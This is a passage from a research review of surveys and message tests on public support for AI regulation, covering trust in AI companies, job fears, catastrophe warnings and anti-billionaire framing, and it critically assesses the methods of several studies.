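The survey may understate the link between distrust of AI companies and support for bans. All three ban statements favored a ban, so people who tend to agree with any statement could score higher on both support for bans and trust in AI companies. This would make trusting people look keener on bans than they are. The problem is smaller for slowing AI, because the survey included a reversed statement about that policy.

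Overall, people who said they trusted governments were less supportive of both policies, with correlations of −0.28 for slowing AI and −0.20 for bans. This is probably because they usually trust AI companies and AI itself too, and those attitudes go with less support for restrictions. Campaigners would therefore be wrong to assume that people who trust the government are more likely to support them. The positive effect in the table appears only when comparing people with the same level of trust in AI companies and the technology. Among them, those who trust the government more want more restrictions, which makes sense if they expect the restrictions to work.

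### Trust and regulation in seven countries

In their December 2025 survey, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, with 5.4 in the United States and 5.5 in Britain. The researchers then estimated how agreement differed between groups, holding other characteristics constant.

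| Comparison | Difference in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| High education rather than low | +0.66 |
| See AI as a risk rather than an opportunity | +0.63 |
| High income rather than low | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over rather than 18–34 | +0.60 |
| High knowledge of AI rather than low | +0.26 |
| High trust in technology firms rather than low | +0.13 |
| High trust in government rather than low | +0.12 |
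| Left-wing rather than centrist | +0.09 |
| Right-wing rather than centrist | −0.04 |

The last four differences are too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Trust and ideology had no clear relationship with support for regulation, while seeing AI as a risk had one of the strongest relationships with it.

The estimated link between trust in technology firms and support for AI regulation is positive, the opposite of what the theory of distrust predicts. The supplementary table marks it as statistically significant, but the estimate is only about 1.7 times its standard error, which falls short of the usual standard. Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a version that compared people who agreed that AI requires regulation with everyone else. There, the odds of agreeing were about 30% higher among people with high trust in technology firms, and the result did meet the standard. The evidence for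 a positive link is therefore weak, but the table contains no evidence that distrustful people are more likely to want regulation.

Distrust was associated with different views about who should make the rules. The proposals in the conjoint experiment varied in whether governments or technology firms would develop the regulation. Respondents with high trust in technology firms slightly preferred governments, and those with little trust preferred them more strongly. The preference was also stronger among respondents who trusted the government. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may not want regulation more than someone who trusts the company, but would be less willing to let OpenAI write it.

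Even so, the preference for government over company control was surprisingly weak. Proposals were 3 percentage points more likely to be chosen if they put governments rather than technology firms in charge, and 12 points more likely if they put safety before innovation. If anger at companies were the main reason people want regulation, letting the companies write it should have been much less popular.

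Countries also varied around the small average. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, most strongly in China. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference. Across all seven countries, the preference for governments was about 5 points for AI in policing and 3 points for AI in warfare, but less than 1 point for AI in the workplace. The preference for safety was more consistent. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was statistically significant in every country except China.

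Lundgren and Tallberg also compared "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of these. Safety had an 8.5-point smaller effect on elite respondents' choices, and government control had an 8.6-point larger effect. The less privileged group cared more about safety but was less interested in handing control to the government, which complicates the idea of a people united against the companies.

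That comparison pools all seven countries, however, and high incomes were much more common among respondents in India and China than in Britain, Germany or the United States. Indian and Chinese respondents also had the weakest preference for safety, and Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government control. Some of the apparent difference between elites and others may therefore be a difference between countries.

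### Why the two surveys disagree

Wording is probably a large part of the explanation. A person who wants AI to develop as fast as possible could still agree that it "requires regulation", perhaps because clear rules would help companies invest. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents rated even proposals meant to strengthen innovation above the neutral point. Educated and well-paid people were especially likely to agree that AI requires regulation, but the elite respondents cared less about safety. Supporters of the industry would find it much harder to accept a statement about regulation that "slows down AI development", so distrust of the companies is more likely to affect responses.

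The surveys also measured different kinds of trust. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in technology companies in general, which could include a phone maker or an online shop. The American survey asked about AI companies, and one question was whether those companies could control their systems. Someone who admires OpenAI's staff but thinks nobody could control a very advanced AI would count as less trusting. That answer would strengthen the link between "distrust" and support for restrictions, even though it expresses fear of the technology more than hostility to the company.

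Perceived risk accounts for another part of the disagreement between the surveys. Lundgren and Tallberg held it constant in all their estimates, so their results are best compared with the American figures that do the same. In that comparison, trust in companies makes no clear difference to support for bans in either survey. The results still differ on slowing AI down, where the American survey found a modest effect of −0.14.

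Careless answers could have added to the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources, and 39% of the sample failed to do so. The test was demanding, but people who choose high numbers without reading would appear both to trust technology firms and to favor regulation. Such answers could create a small positive link or hide a small negative one. The conjoint experiment is less vulnerable because respondents had to choose between two proposals, and its results barely changed when the researchers excluded everyone who had failed the test.

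A single estimate for all seven countries could miss an effect of distrust in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg allowed average support to differ by country, but not the effect of trust. If distrust raised support by 0.3 points in the United States and made no difference elsewhere, their estimate would be only about 0.04 points.

The timing of the two surveys may also matter, although they cannot show how much because their questions differed. In mid-2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, Americans who trusted their government were trusting Joe Biden's administration, while those who trusted it in December 2025 were trusting Donald Trump's, which favored faster AI development and fewer rules. Trust in government could therefore predict different views on AI in different years even if nobody changed their mind about regulation.

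Of these explanations, wording and perceived risk have the best support. A survey could test both by asking the same Americans whether AI requires regulation and whether the government should slow it down, then reporting the results with and without controls for perceived risk.

### Whether distrust comes before fear

Holding perceived risk constant roughly halved the link between distrust and support for slowing AI. One possible explanation is that distrust causes fear. Someone who thinks that OpenAI puts profit before safety has a good reason to expect its products to be dangerous, and may want them slowed down for that reason. If so, distrust does increase support, and holding perceived risk constant hides part of its effect. Another possibility is that people who become convinced that AI could kill everyone lose trust in the companies building it and also want it slowed down. If so, making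 people angrier at the companies would increase support much less than the original correlation suggests.

Support for regulation could come before distrust of AI companies. People who already want strict rules may pay attention when companies lobby against those rules, and trust the companies less as a result.

A more general attitude could lie behind all three. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) cites 2023 work by Schepman and Rodway that linked distrust of corporations to negative attitudes toward AI, and general trust to positive ones. A person who distrusts every large company may dislike AI partly because large companies make it. That would fit the idea that an older resentment has carried over to AI, but people can dislike AI without supporting regulation.

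Flanders and Nungsari studied how wider values relate to views of AI, using answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including the United States but not Britain. Asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, about 57% of those who chose an answer said good. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favorable view overall and among the leading predictors in every country. How trust related to views of AI depended on the country and on whom people trusted.

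This suggests that some people dislike AI companies because they are wary of new technology in general. These people might well support a slowdown even if they thought the companies were honest. The American survey also suggests this, since trust in AI technology predicted support for both policies better than trust in AI companies did.

People's broad outlooks do not determine their views on AI, however. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions on AI. The share who thought AI good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. Distrust of institutions can also make people trust AI more rather than less. Flanders and Nungsari cite research on online content moderation in which people who distrusted human moderators were sometimes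 more trusting of AI. A voter who believes that officials are corrupt might prefer to have a machine make the officials' decisions.

The overlap between two opinions can also mislead when both are common. Suppose that 70% of voters distrust AI companies, 80% want regulation, and the two opinions are unrelated. Then 56% would hold both. A campaign could truthfully announce that most voters distrust AI companies and want them regulated, even if distrust had not led any of them to support regulation. Only an experiment that changed people's trust, for example by showing some of them evidence that a company had broken a safety promise, could show whether distrust increases support for regulation.

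## Do worries about jobs and fairness lead to support for rules against catastrophe?

Worries about jobs sometimes increase support for regulating AI, though usually only slightly. Nobody knows whether they increase support for rules against catastrophe, because no published experiment seems to have shown people a message about jobs or fairness and then asked them about such rules, for example mandatory tests for whether an AI can help build a weapon. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed. Stories about catastrophe do not make people care less about everyday harms, but Germans who expected AI to replace more workers in their occupation were slightly less supportive of strict safety oversight.

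Campaigners would like fear for jobs to lead to support for rules against catastrophe, because that fear is so common. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

### Two rival claims

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that everyday worries about AI could merge into one political cause, as separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually did for the environment. They expect politicians who hear complaints about AI from many kinds of people to pass broad laws. Their main example is the public reaction to teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. A government could respond by requiring independent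 audits and safety tests before release, imposing legal liability and protecting whistleblowers. Officials could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks.

Worries about jobs, fairness or children could help bring about rules against catastrophe without changing anyone's mind about catastrophe. A parent who demands tests for chatbots that encourage self-harm may help create a testing agency without ever thinking about bioweapons. Surveys and experiments can only test whether someone's worry about jobs or children makes that same person more favorable to rules against catastrophe.

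The rival claim is that everyday worries draw attention away from catastrophic risks. Voters have limited attention, and legislators who have just set an age limit for chatbots may feel they have dealt with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without giving the government wider powers.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

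Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to press for action on AI risks. In October 2025, the foundation and its partners tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The test used MaxDiff to find which of the 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Respondents answered 15 questions each, and every question showed four messages chosen at random. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is plenty for ranking them against each other.

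Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so that theme seems to work however a campaigner words it.

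Some groups departed from this order. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. Women responded more than men did to messages about children, and even people without children ranked that theme second. Inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and mental health among those aged 35 to 44. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups but came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is wrong.

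The poor score for inequality is some evidence against the view that populist anger is the best way to win support. The populist complaint about AI centers on unfair shares, but most Americans in this test found other reasons to act more compelling. People in their late twenties and early thirties were the exception, which fits the evidence that young adults have turned against AI companies fastest.

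The result for weapons is more encouraging for people who worry about catastrophe. Messages about AI helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better than messages about inequality. Messages about existential risk, a narrower subject, did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the score for weapons. They also note that the test ran in the days before *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile attack, arrived on Netflix.

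### Why a low rank does not mean a message fails

A MaxDiff does not measure how well a message persuades people, which is what a campaign needs to know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of voters favor mandatory safety tests. A message about jobs might leave support at 60%, because everyone who likes it takes it as an argument for job retraining. A message about extinction might strike most people as absurd but convince enough of the others to raise support to 65%. The extinction message would then be the better choice for a campaign about testing, even though it would come last in a MaxDiff.

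The test also didn't show which policies people would act to support. Someone moved by a message about jobs might sign a petition for unemployment benefits. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Concern about jobs, the highest-ranked theme, may therefore not lead to much demand for political action on jobs, let alone on weapons or runaway systems.

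Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rises to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Since one message can change a theme's score this much, the three about existential risk cannot represent every possible warning. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could compare only a few messages, although they found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

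The researchers explain the failure of appeals to existential risk with three ideas from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. All three are plausible, but the ideas come from work on other subjects, and the researchers say they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since the 1983 film *The Day After* affected public opinion about it. The researchers answer that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

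The authors have a stake in the result, and they wrote all 18 messages. They come from Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Seismic had already concluded from a survey of five countries in June 2025 that jobs and relationships were good subjects for mobilizing the public, and the paper presents the message test as validation of that conclusion. If messages about existential risk had done best, the result would have undermined the strategy that the authors recommend.

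But they fear extinction themselves and say warnings of "mortal danger" first moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail. Their claim about laws deserves more suspicion than their ranking. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a short summary of the paper, says the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The paper's limitations section calls the same theory contingent, and the message test did not examine it.

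### Do stories about catastrophe distract from everyday harms?

People who work on problems such as biased algorithms often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, though half of those in the second experiment were British.

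Each participant saw five news headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table gives the effect of the same headlines on views of *immediate* harms, with significance corrected for the large number of hypotheses.

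| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
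| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven estimates suggests distraction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the study as a refutation of the distraction claim. That conclusion is well supported, but there is less support for the stronger idea in the essay's title, that worries about AI reinforce each other. The first experiment found some evidence of reinforcement, and the third found a smaller effect that could be due to chance. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

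A study in which people read for a few minutes also cannot show what happens over years in a newspaper or a parliament, where space and time are limited. The same person can worry about catastrophe and about jobs and fairness, but time a committee spends on one concern may leave less for the other.

For a campaign that starts from jobs, the more useful question is whether reading about immediate harms makes people more or less worried about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help answer it, because one group read about immediate harms and also rated existential risks, and its ratings can be compared with the control group's. The main article plots every group's ratings of existential risks, but it concentrates on the distraction claim and reports no statistical test of this difference. The data are public, so another researcher could run one. The first two experiments also asked about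 a petition for responsible AI development, and the second asked about AI policies. Those answers would bear more directly on support for regulation than the published results, which concern only how people judge the risks.

They used factor analysis, a method that looks for sets of questions that people tend to answer alike, and found that existential and immediate risks formed separate sets. Worry about bias or misinformation is therefore at least partly distinct from fear of extinction. The two can still go together to some degree, but a campaigner cannot assume that raising one will raise the other. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* combined the two in its measure of perceived risk, so the strong link it found between perceived risk and support for bans could come from either kind of fear.

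### Experiments on threatened jobs

Several researchers have prompted people to think about AI and work, then measured their political views. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed some participants news about technology's effect on routine work and others news about its effect on white-collar work, while a placebo group read neither. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, gave US workers information about the risk of job loss in particular occupations. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who told people that "transformative AI" might arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060.

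In *Public Support for technology regulation*, Kuo and Gallego (2023) surveyed about 3,500 people in each of five EU countries about six economic policies, such as giving unions more say over new technology at work. Some respondents were also told that the policies could protect workers, some that they could reduce growth or raise prices, and some were told both.

In the British study, some participants used AI instead of reading about it. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. All did three office-style tasks, including improving an email about a workplace dispute. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

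| Study | Main outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and Witko | Support for regulating AI | Modest effect on average, strong among people who know more about technology |
| Golin and Rauh | Taxes and government handouts | The information changed preferred levels of both |
| UC Merced | Worry about jobs, support for measures such as retraining | Slightly more worry, no meaningful change in support |
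| Kuo and Gallego | Six policies on technology and the economy | Slight rise after the argument about workers, larger fall after the argument about costs |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Job fears, views of AI, social policy, left-right position | No change in job fears, more favorable views of AI, a move to the left |

These outcomes are mostly about money and work. Heinrich and Witko asked about regulating AI, which is closer to the question of rules against catastrophe, but people who have just read about layoffs are probably thinking of layoffs when they answer. Only the British study asked directly about something like catastrophe, namely whether AI "poses a serious threat to humanity".

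Its results cast some doubt on the idea that support for left-wing economic demands and support for safety rules rise together. Participants who used ChatGPT became more supportive of government training programs and placed themselves further to the left, but they were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using AI would make people fear for their jobs and dislike the technology. They now suspect that users expected to benefit from AI and wanted the government to help those who would not.

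Using ChatGPT did not increase job fears, so this study did not test their effects. Question order may also partly explain the move to the left. Participants answered the social policy questions first, and after supporting several left-wing policies they may have felt obliged to call themselves left-wing. The sample consisted of early adopters, at a time when most people had never used the technology. Evidence on redistribution is also unsettled. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, argues that workers exposed to AI often expect higher earnings, so exposure is more likely to weaken support for redistribution than to strengthen it.

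In Kuo and Gallego's experiment, when people heard that a policy would protect workers at some cost to the economy, the cost affected their answers more than the protection did. Advocates who justify AI rules as a way to protect jobs may therefore give opponents a strong reply, that the rules would hurt growth. A rule against catastrophe also has costs, but its benefits do not depend on whether automation is good for workers.

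### Do people who expect job losses want safety rules?

Survey correlations are weaker evidence than experiments, but one survey came close to measuring both job worries and support for rules against catastrophe. For *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, Vesely and Kim (2024) surveyed 1,434 people in Spain and 1,430 in Germany in September 2023. More than 60% in each country supported "much stricter regulatory oversight over safety of commercial artificial intelligence research". Respondents were also asked what share of workers in their occupation AI would replace within ten years.

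People who expected more replacement were less supportive of strict oversight. Each additional standard deviation of expected replacement was associated with a drop in support of 0.11 standard deviations in Germany and 0.07 in Spain, with age, income and other characteristics held constant. The Spanish result was only marginally significant. These differences are small, but they are in the opposite direction from what the adding-up claim predicts.

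Vesely and Kim offer two explanations. People may think that safety rules make AI more trustworthy and so help businesses adopt it, which would speed up job losses. Or people who fear for their jobs may want laws about jobs, and see safety laws as competition for politicians' attention. This second explanation is a small-scale version of the crowding-out claim. A third possibility is that the question did not measure worry. A programmer who is enthusiastic about AI might predict that it will replace half of all programmers, welcome the change, and oppose any rule that would delay it.

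Altruism was a better predictor of support for oversight. In both countries, respondents who said they were willing to share without expecting anything in return were somewhat more supportive, as were people who avoid taking risks. Concern for others may lead people to support safety rules more readily than concern for their own jobs does, although being willing to share is not quite the same as believing that AI's gains are unfairly distributed.

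In North America, people with negative views of AI's economic effects are more likely to support regulating it. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and grouped them by how they expected AI to affect companies, consumers and workers. The largest group, 37.5%, thought that companies would profit while workers lost jobs and customers paid more for worse products. This view is close to the populist complaint about fairness. Respondents could pick up to three policies from a list of ten, and members of this group were more likely than the optimists to choose taxing and regulating AI. They were also more likely to choose cuts in immigration.

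Regulating AI and retraining were the two most popular choices in every group. But every option on the list was a way to manage the economic downsides of technology, and Borwein and colleagues classify regulation as a way to prevent job losses. A respondent who chose it could have had in mind a limit on automated call centers. The study is therefore evidence of a link between a sense of unfairness and demand for some kind of regulation, but it didn't test support for rules meant to stop a catastrophe.

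*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment from June 2026, comes closer to measuring whether worries about jobs and fairness carry over to support for rules against catastrophe. According to its registration, participants are randomly assigned to one of three videos and one of two conditions concerning information about capital. Separate indexes measure support for redistribution, taxes on capital and regulation specific to AI. If a treatment raised support for redistribution but did not change support for AI regulation, that would be evidence of diversion. However, the registration does not list the questions in the regulation index, so even a clear rise might reflect support for rules about work. Campaign research does not yet settle the question either. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with everyday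 harms and ends with catastrophe, but it bases this advice on focus groups, not on a controlled comparison with other stories.

### Three meanings of losing control

Loss of control looks like a natural bridge between everyday worries and catastrophe, because people use the phrase for both. It has at least three meanings:

- **Losing a say over one's own life.** An employer replaces part of a job with software, and the employee has no vote on it. Stronger unions or a right to appeal to a human manager might help.
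- **Companies escaping public control.** A few firms become too rich and too important for governments to restrain. The usual remedies are antitrust action, taxes and public oversight.
- **Humans losing control of AI systems.** A system pursues aims that nobody intended, and its operators cannot stop it. This is the catastrophic risk, and it calls for testing, shutdown requirements or a pause.

Solving one of these problems can leave another unsolved or make it worse. An AI that always obeyed the company that owned it would remove the danger of a runaway system but give that company more power. A government that took over the AI companies would bring them under public control but could still lose control of the systems it built.

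Trippenbach and colleagues use the phrase in two of these senses in the same paper. They report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about "loss-of-control scenarios", in which AI escapes its makers. Later, they describe a group of technically skilled workers who saw AI as part of "a wider narrative of loss of control". The quotations that follow are about exploitation and money. One participant from Illinois said of rich people and "tech bros" that "they just see dollar signs". This participant was plainly worried about losing power to other people rather than to AI.

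The worries of another group in Seismic's research, the mostly affluent and progressive "World Guardians", are also hard to classify. In this group, 57% worried about AI decision-making in warfare and 54% about its use in politics. The worry about warfare could be about a machine that defies its commanders or about commanders who choose to let a machine decide. Rules requiring a human decision would address the second case, but the first would require some assurance that humans could enforce those rules.

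The evidence on whether respondents keep the three meanings apart is indirect. When Kuo and Gallego analyzed which of their six policies drew similar answers, the main pattern was general agreement with all of them. Beyond that, attitudes toward big technology firms such as Amazon formed one pattern and attitudes toward digital monitoring at work formed another. This suggests that Europeans distinguish, at least partly, between the power of large companies and an employer's control over their own day. None of the six policies concerned AI that escapes human control. Hoes and Gilardi treated existential and immediate risks separately, which adds some evidence, but no study here asked the same people about all three meanings.

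Until someone does, polls on control are hard to interpret. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which could reflect any of the three worries. Pollsters could separate them by describing a powerful AI that never disobeys the company that owns it and asking people how they feel about it. The description should reassure people who fear a runaway system but not those who fear the company.

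## Does blaming billionaires win support for AI regulation?

Blaming billionaires is popular, but no published experiment seems to show that it wins support for AI regulation. The belief that it does comes mainly from a British study in which most people, including most supporters of the right-wing populist party Reform UK, wanted to rein in billionaires, but the survey question did not mention AI. American researchers have run randomized experiments with messages that blame corporations, but their published results cover how well people understand AI, not which rules they want.

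### How the UK Compass study worked

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) tests arguments for regulating AI, using Diffusion's survey of British attitudes to the technology. Daniel Stone runs Diffusion, and philanthropic donors paid for the work. Stone says, without naming the donors, that none of them influenced the questions or findings.

YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults online between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The sample included extra Black and Asian respondents and voters from closely contested constituencies, and Diffusion weighted the responses to correct for this. People who would not state their ethnicity or education received no weight, which left 2,774. The published margin of error is 2.7 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 1,300 people would give. Stone also moderated five focus groups with 48 participants in April 2026.

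Diffusion formed its six attitude groups with latent class analysis, a method for finding people who answer a set of questions in similar patterns.

| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI's future | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | Oldest group, and only 31% have used AI |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 3% trust the government to control AI |
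| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | Well educated, heavy users of AI |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | Mostly men, and the only group in which most are excited about AI |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | Heavy users who trust the government more than most |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | Often unsure what they think |

The Alarmed Populists may not be populists in Mudde's sense. Diffusion grouped people by their concern and excitement about AI, their trust, their view of AI's pace, and who they expected to gain. It did not group them by whether they believed that the people should rule, a belief Wuttke and colleagues treat as essential to populism.

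### The billionaire question

Diffusion asked people to choose between two aims, to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or to "encourage and support business and engineers to drive growth". The first won by 63.5% to 27.1%. It led by 90% to 6% among people who intended to vote Green, 62% to 31% among Labour supporters, and 55% to 34% among Reform supporters. Conservatives were almost evenly divided, at 47% to 49%.

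Diffusion concluded that campaigners might do better presenting AI regulation as "reining in billionaire tech power" than as consumer protection. It says this is the only frame it tested that unites supporters of the Greens and Reform, the two parties that have gained most from Labour's losses.

The question does not show that blaming billionaires wins support for AI regulation because, as reported, neither option mentions AI, a regulator or any rule. Someone who chose the first may have wanted a wealth tax or limits on political donations. Even if most people blame billionaires, using that blame to argue for AI regulation may not increase support for it.

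The wording also favored the first option, since few people would defend "unchecked" power. A voter could easily want both to restrain billionaires and to support engineers.

Regulation is also more popular than reining in billionaires. In the same survey, 85% agreed that strong laws were needed to make AI safe, while 10% preferred to trust the companies. When Diffusion offered a similar choice about government powers, 78% wanted officials to be able to investigate, audit and if necessary halt risky AI systems. A campaign that presents such laws as an attack on billionaires would tie a very popular policy to a less popular sentiment. Since 85% favored strong laws and 27.1% preferred supporting business to reining in billionaires, at least 12% must have held both views. The attack could put off these respondents, who already support the laws.

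With support at 85%, few people are left to convert. The better case for blaming billionaires is that it might make existing supporters care more. In places, Diffusion advises politicians to mention "US tech billionaires" mainly when they need to mobilize people, but it did not test whether the phrase makes anyone act. It found that 57% of Alarmed Populists had signed a petition in the past year, so they are an active group, but those petitions may have been about any issue.

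### Five messages about AI

Diffusion used a dial test, which came closer to testing persuasion. Every respondent heard recordings of five messages in random order and moved a slider on a scale of 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found each one. The slider started at 50, and respondents had to move it at least once every two seconds. After each recording, they gave the message an overall rating.

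| Message | Main demand | Slider after ten seconds | Overall rating | Alarmed Populists' rating | Market Optimists' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 | 84 | 70 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 | 79 | 69 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 61.9 | 72.2 | 79 | 65 |
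| Long-term | Safeguards that keep AI under human control | 53.9 | 70.4 | 77 | 68 |
| Innovation and growth | Flexible rules that favor innovation | 62.5 | 67.1 | 61 | 75 |

Stone concluded that messages do best when they name an actor, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. The advice is sensible, but five messages are too few to establish it. The messages differed in subject, policy and tone as well as in whom they named, and there was no control group that heard no message. The copyright message may have ranked first because people sympathize with artists. To isolate the effect of blame, Diffusion would have had to play some people the same recording without its attack on American firms led by billionaires.

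The regulator message weakens the case that the result supports blaming billionaires, because it suggests that a clear remedy can win people over with little emphasis on a villain. The message came second even though, by Stone's description, the actor it names is the regulator. Its demand is also the closest of the five to AI safety regulation. Support rose by 11 to 18 points in every group during the twelve seconds when the recording turned to the regulator's powers.

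Blame seemed to help the copyright message. The average score climbed 11.6 points in eight seconds around the line "that's not progress; it's robbery", the steepest rise in any of the recordings.

The effect of blame is harder to interpret in the workers message. The speaker accused "global corporations" of planning to replace British workers with AI and "pocket the profits". At that point, scores fell to 47.5 among the Uncertain Middle and 48.9 among the Disengaged Traditionalists, both below the neutral score of 50. Stone thinks these listeners disliked the prospect of workers being replaced, not the message. That may be right, because scores were also low in the regulator message while the speaker was describing risks. But listeners were supposed to rate persuasiveness, and some may have found the accusation unconvincing. If both a rise and a fall in scores count as success, the test cannot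 show that blame has failed.

The two messages that attacked companies also divided people more. Alarmed Populists rated the copyright and workers messages about 14 points higher than Market Optimists did. The gap was about 10 points or less for the regulator and long-term messages.

Another problem with the workers message was that it opened with patriotic language about British workers, which many focus group participants with professional jobs disliked. Farah, who works on digital inclusion for a council in Birmingham, said, "It's written about us", not for people like her. Flora, an employment lawyer, suggested keeping the substance but talking about workers in call centers, hospitals and warehouses instead. Both objected to the nationalism, so a message that blamed the same companies without the patriotic language might have done better.

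### How the catastrophe message did

The long-term message, about keeping AI under human control, did worse on the slider than the others. Diffusion says people do not engage with this argument. In one focus group, Kirstie called this kind of warning "scaremongering" and compared it to worries that computers would fail in 2000. Freya thought people could just pull the plug.

The overall ratings are more favorable to the warning about runaway AI. It finished five points behind the top-rated message and ahead of the one about innovation. Alarmed Populists, the group most hostile to those in charge, rated it 77, nearly as high as the workers message, which mentions greedy corporations. They found the warning persuasive even though it doesn't mention a billionaire.

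Diffusion also tested two other arguments for regulation, labeled "wealth" and "takeover", each against an argument for innovation. Both won, and the takeover argument did slightly better than the wealth argument among the most populist groups. If "takeover" here means AI escaping human control, this is the study's most direct comparison, and it supports talking about the danger.

Diffusion exaggerates some of the effects of reflecting on a message. It compares the average slider position over a whole recording with the rating afterwards. Because the slider starts at 50, the average is low for any message that gains support as it plays. The score at the end of the recording is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the long-term message rose from 66.1 to 70.4 on reflection, and the innovation message fell only from 68.7 to 67.1, although that small fall hid a sharp split between Alarmed Populists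 and Market Optimists.

### Can a villain turn fear into action?

Stone's best argument for naming a villain comes from the focus groups. Stone broke the discussions into 282 chains of reasoning, each leading from something a participant mentioned to a value they cared about. Participants who talked about "the rich and powerful" tended to think institutions could still act. Those who had given up were more likely to talk about dread and about machines outrunning humans. Stone infers that a named culprit gives frightened people someone to make demands of, whereas fear of AI in general leaves them resigned.

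Blaming powerful people could plausibly make someone more likely to believe in action, because it gives them someone to petition. But only 13 of the 48 participants clearly believed in action and only nine were clearly resigned, while the other 26 expressed both attitudes. An existing interest in politics could also explain the link, since someone who already follows politics is more likely to blame powerful people and to think that pressure on them works.

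Diffusion also asked some questions twice, before and after respondents saw information about how favorably people view AI companies. Support for regulation grew in almost every group. But everyone saw the information, so the change could have come from answering the same question again or from something else in the long questionnaire.

### Experiments that blame the powerful

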